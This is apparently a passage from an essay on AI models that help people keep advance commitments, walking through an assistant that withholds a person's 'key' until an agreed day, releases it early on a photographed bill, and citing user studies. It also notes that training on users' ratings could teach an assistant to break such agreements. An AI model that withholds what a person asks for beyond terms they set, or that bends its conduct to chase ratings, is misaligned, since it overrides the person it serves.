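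The person agrees, and the assistant saves the terms in full. The chatbots with memory in Akbulut and colleagues' study received summaries of earlier conversations, but a summary can easily omit a condition such as "more than 2". There is some indirect evidence that records help. Cheng and colleagues analysed 140,000 prompts donated by 52 people, who had underestimated how often they left personal judgements to AI. After seeing the analysis, many were surprised and dissatisfied, and planned to do this less often. These were only intentions, and they may not last any better than a plan to wait for the 12.

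On day 7 the person writes, "Give me the key." The assistant answers, "On day 0 you asked me to keep it even if you changed your mind, unless something new came up. Has anything happened?" The person says no, they just want the 10. The assistant replies, "Then you'll have the key on day 11, as we agreed. You can withdraw this request at any time."

The assistant tells the person that their two requests conflict, and doesn't try to persuade them that they still want to wait. Anderson and colleagues recommend giving reasons like this and think it may reduce frustration, but they don't test this directly. Akbulut and colleagues cite an experiment in which people followed an AI system's moral advice less often when it came with poor reasons, so the quality of the explanation probably matters. Openness also makes it easier to notice if the assistant later gives way, because the person can compare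 its answer with the saved terms.

Suppose instead that on day 9 the person sends a photograph of the bill from the earlier example, which costs 5 extra if they pay it late. That is more than the agreed limit of 2, so the assistant releases the key immediately. The photograph matters because an impatient person has a reason to invent a bill. Getting the key early is worth 4 to them by the values they hold on day 10.

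The four-day wait lets the person override the agreement, but only after a delay. An instant override would let the day-10 self cancel the agreement, and no override would leave the person without a way out if the terms turned out to be wrong. Anderson and colleagues warn that heavy-handed guidance can make people resist, which is another reason to leave a way out. A delay seems acceptable when the stake is 2 and the person agreed to it in advance. It would be wrong for money that someone might need for food or medicine. In that case, the assistant should release the funds on request and mention the earlier plan without enforcing it.

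The developer would also have to change how it scores these conversations. On day 7 the person would probably rate the assistant poorly for keeping the key, and training on that rating would teach it to break such agreements. The developer could instead score the assistant on whether it kept to the terms, and ask the person separately, before and after the lock opens, whether the terms were fair.
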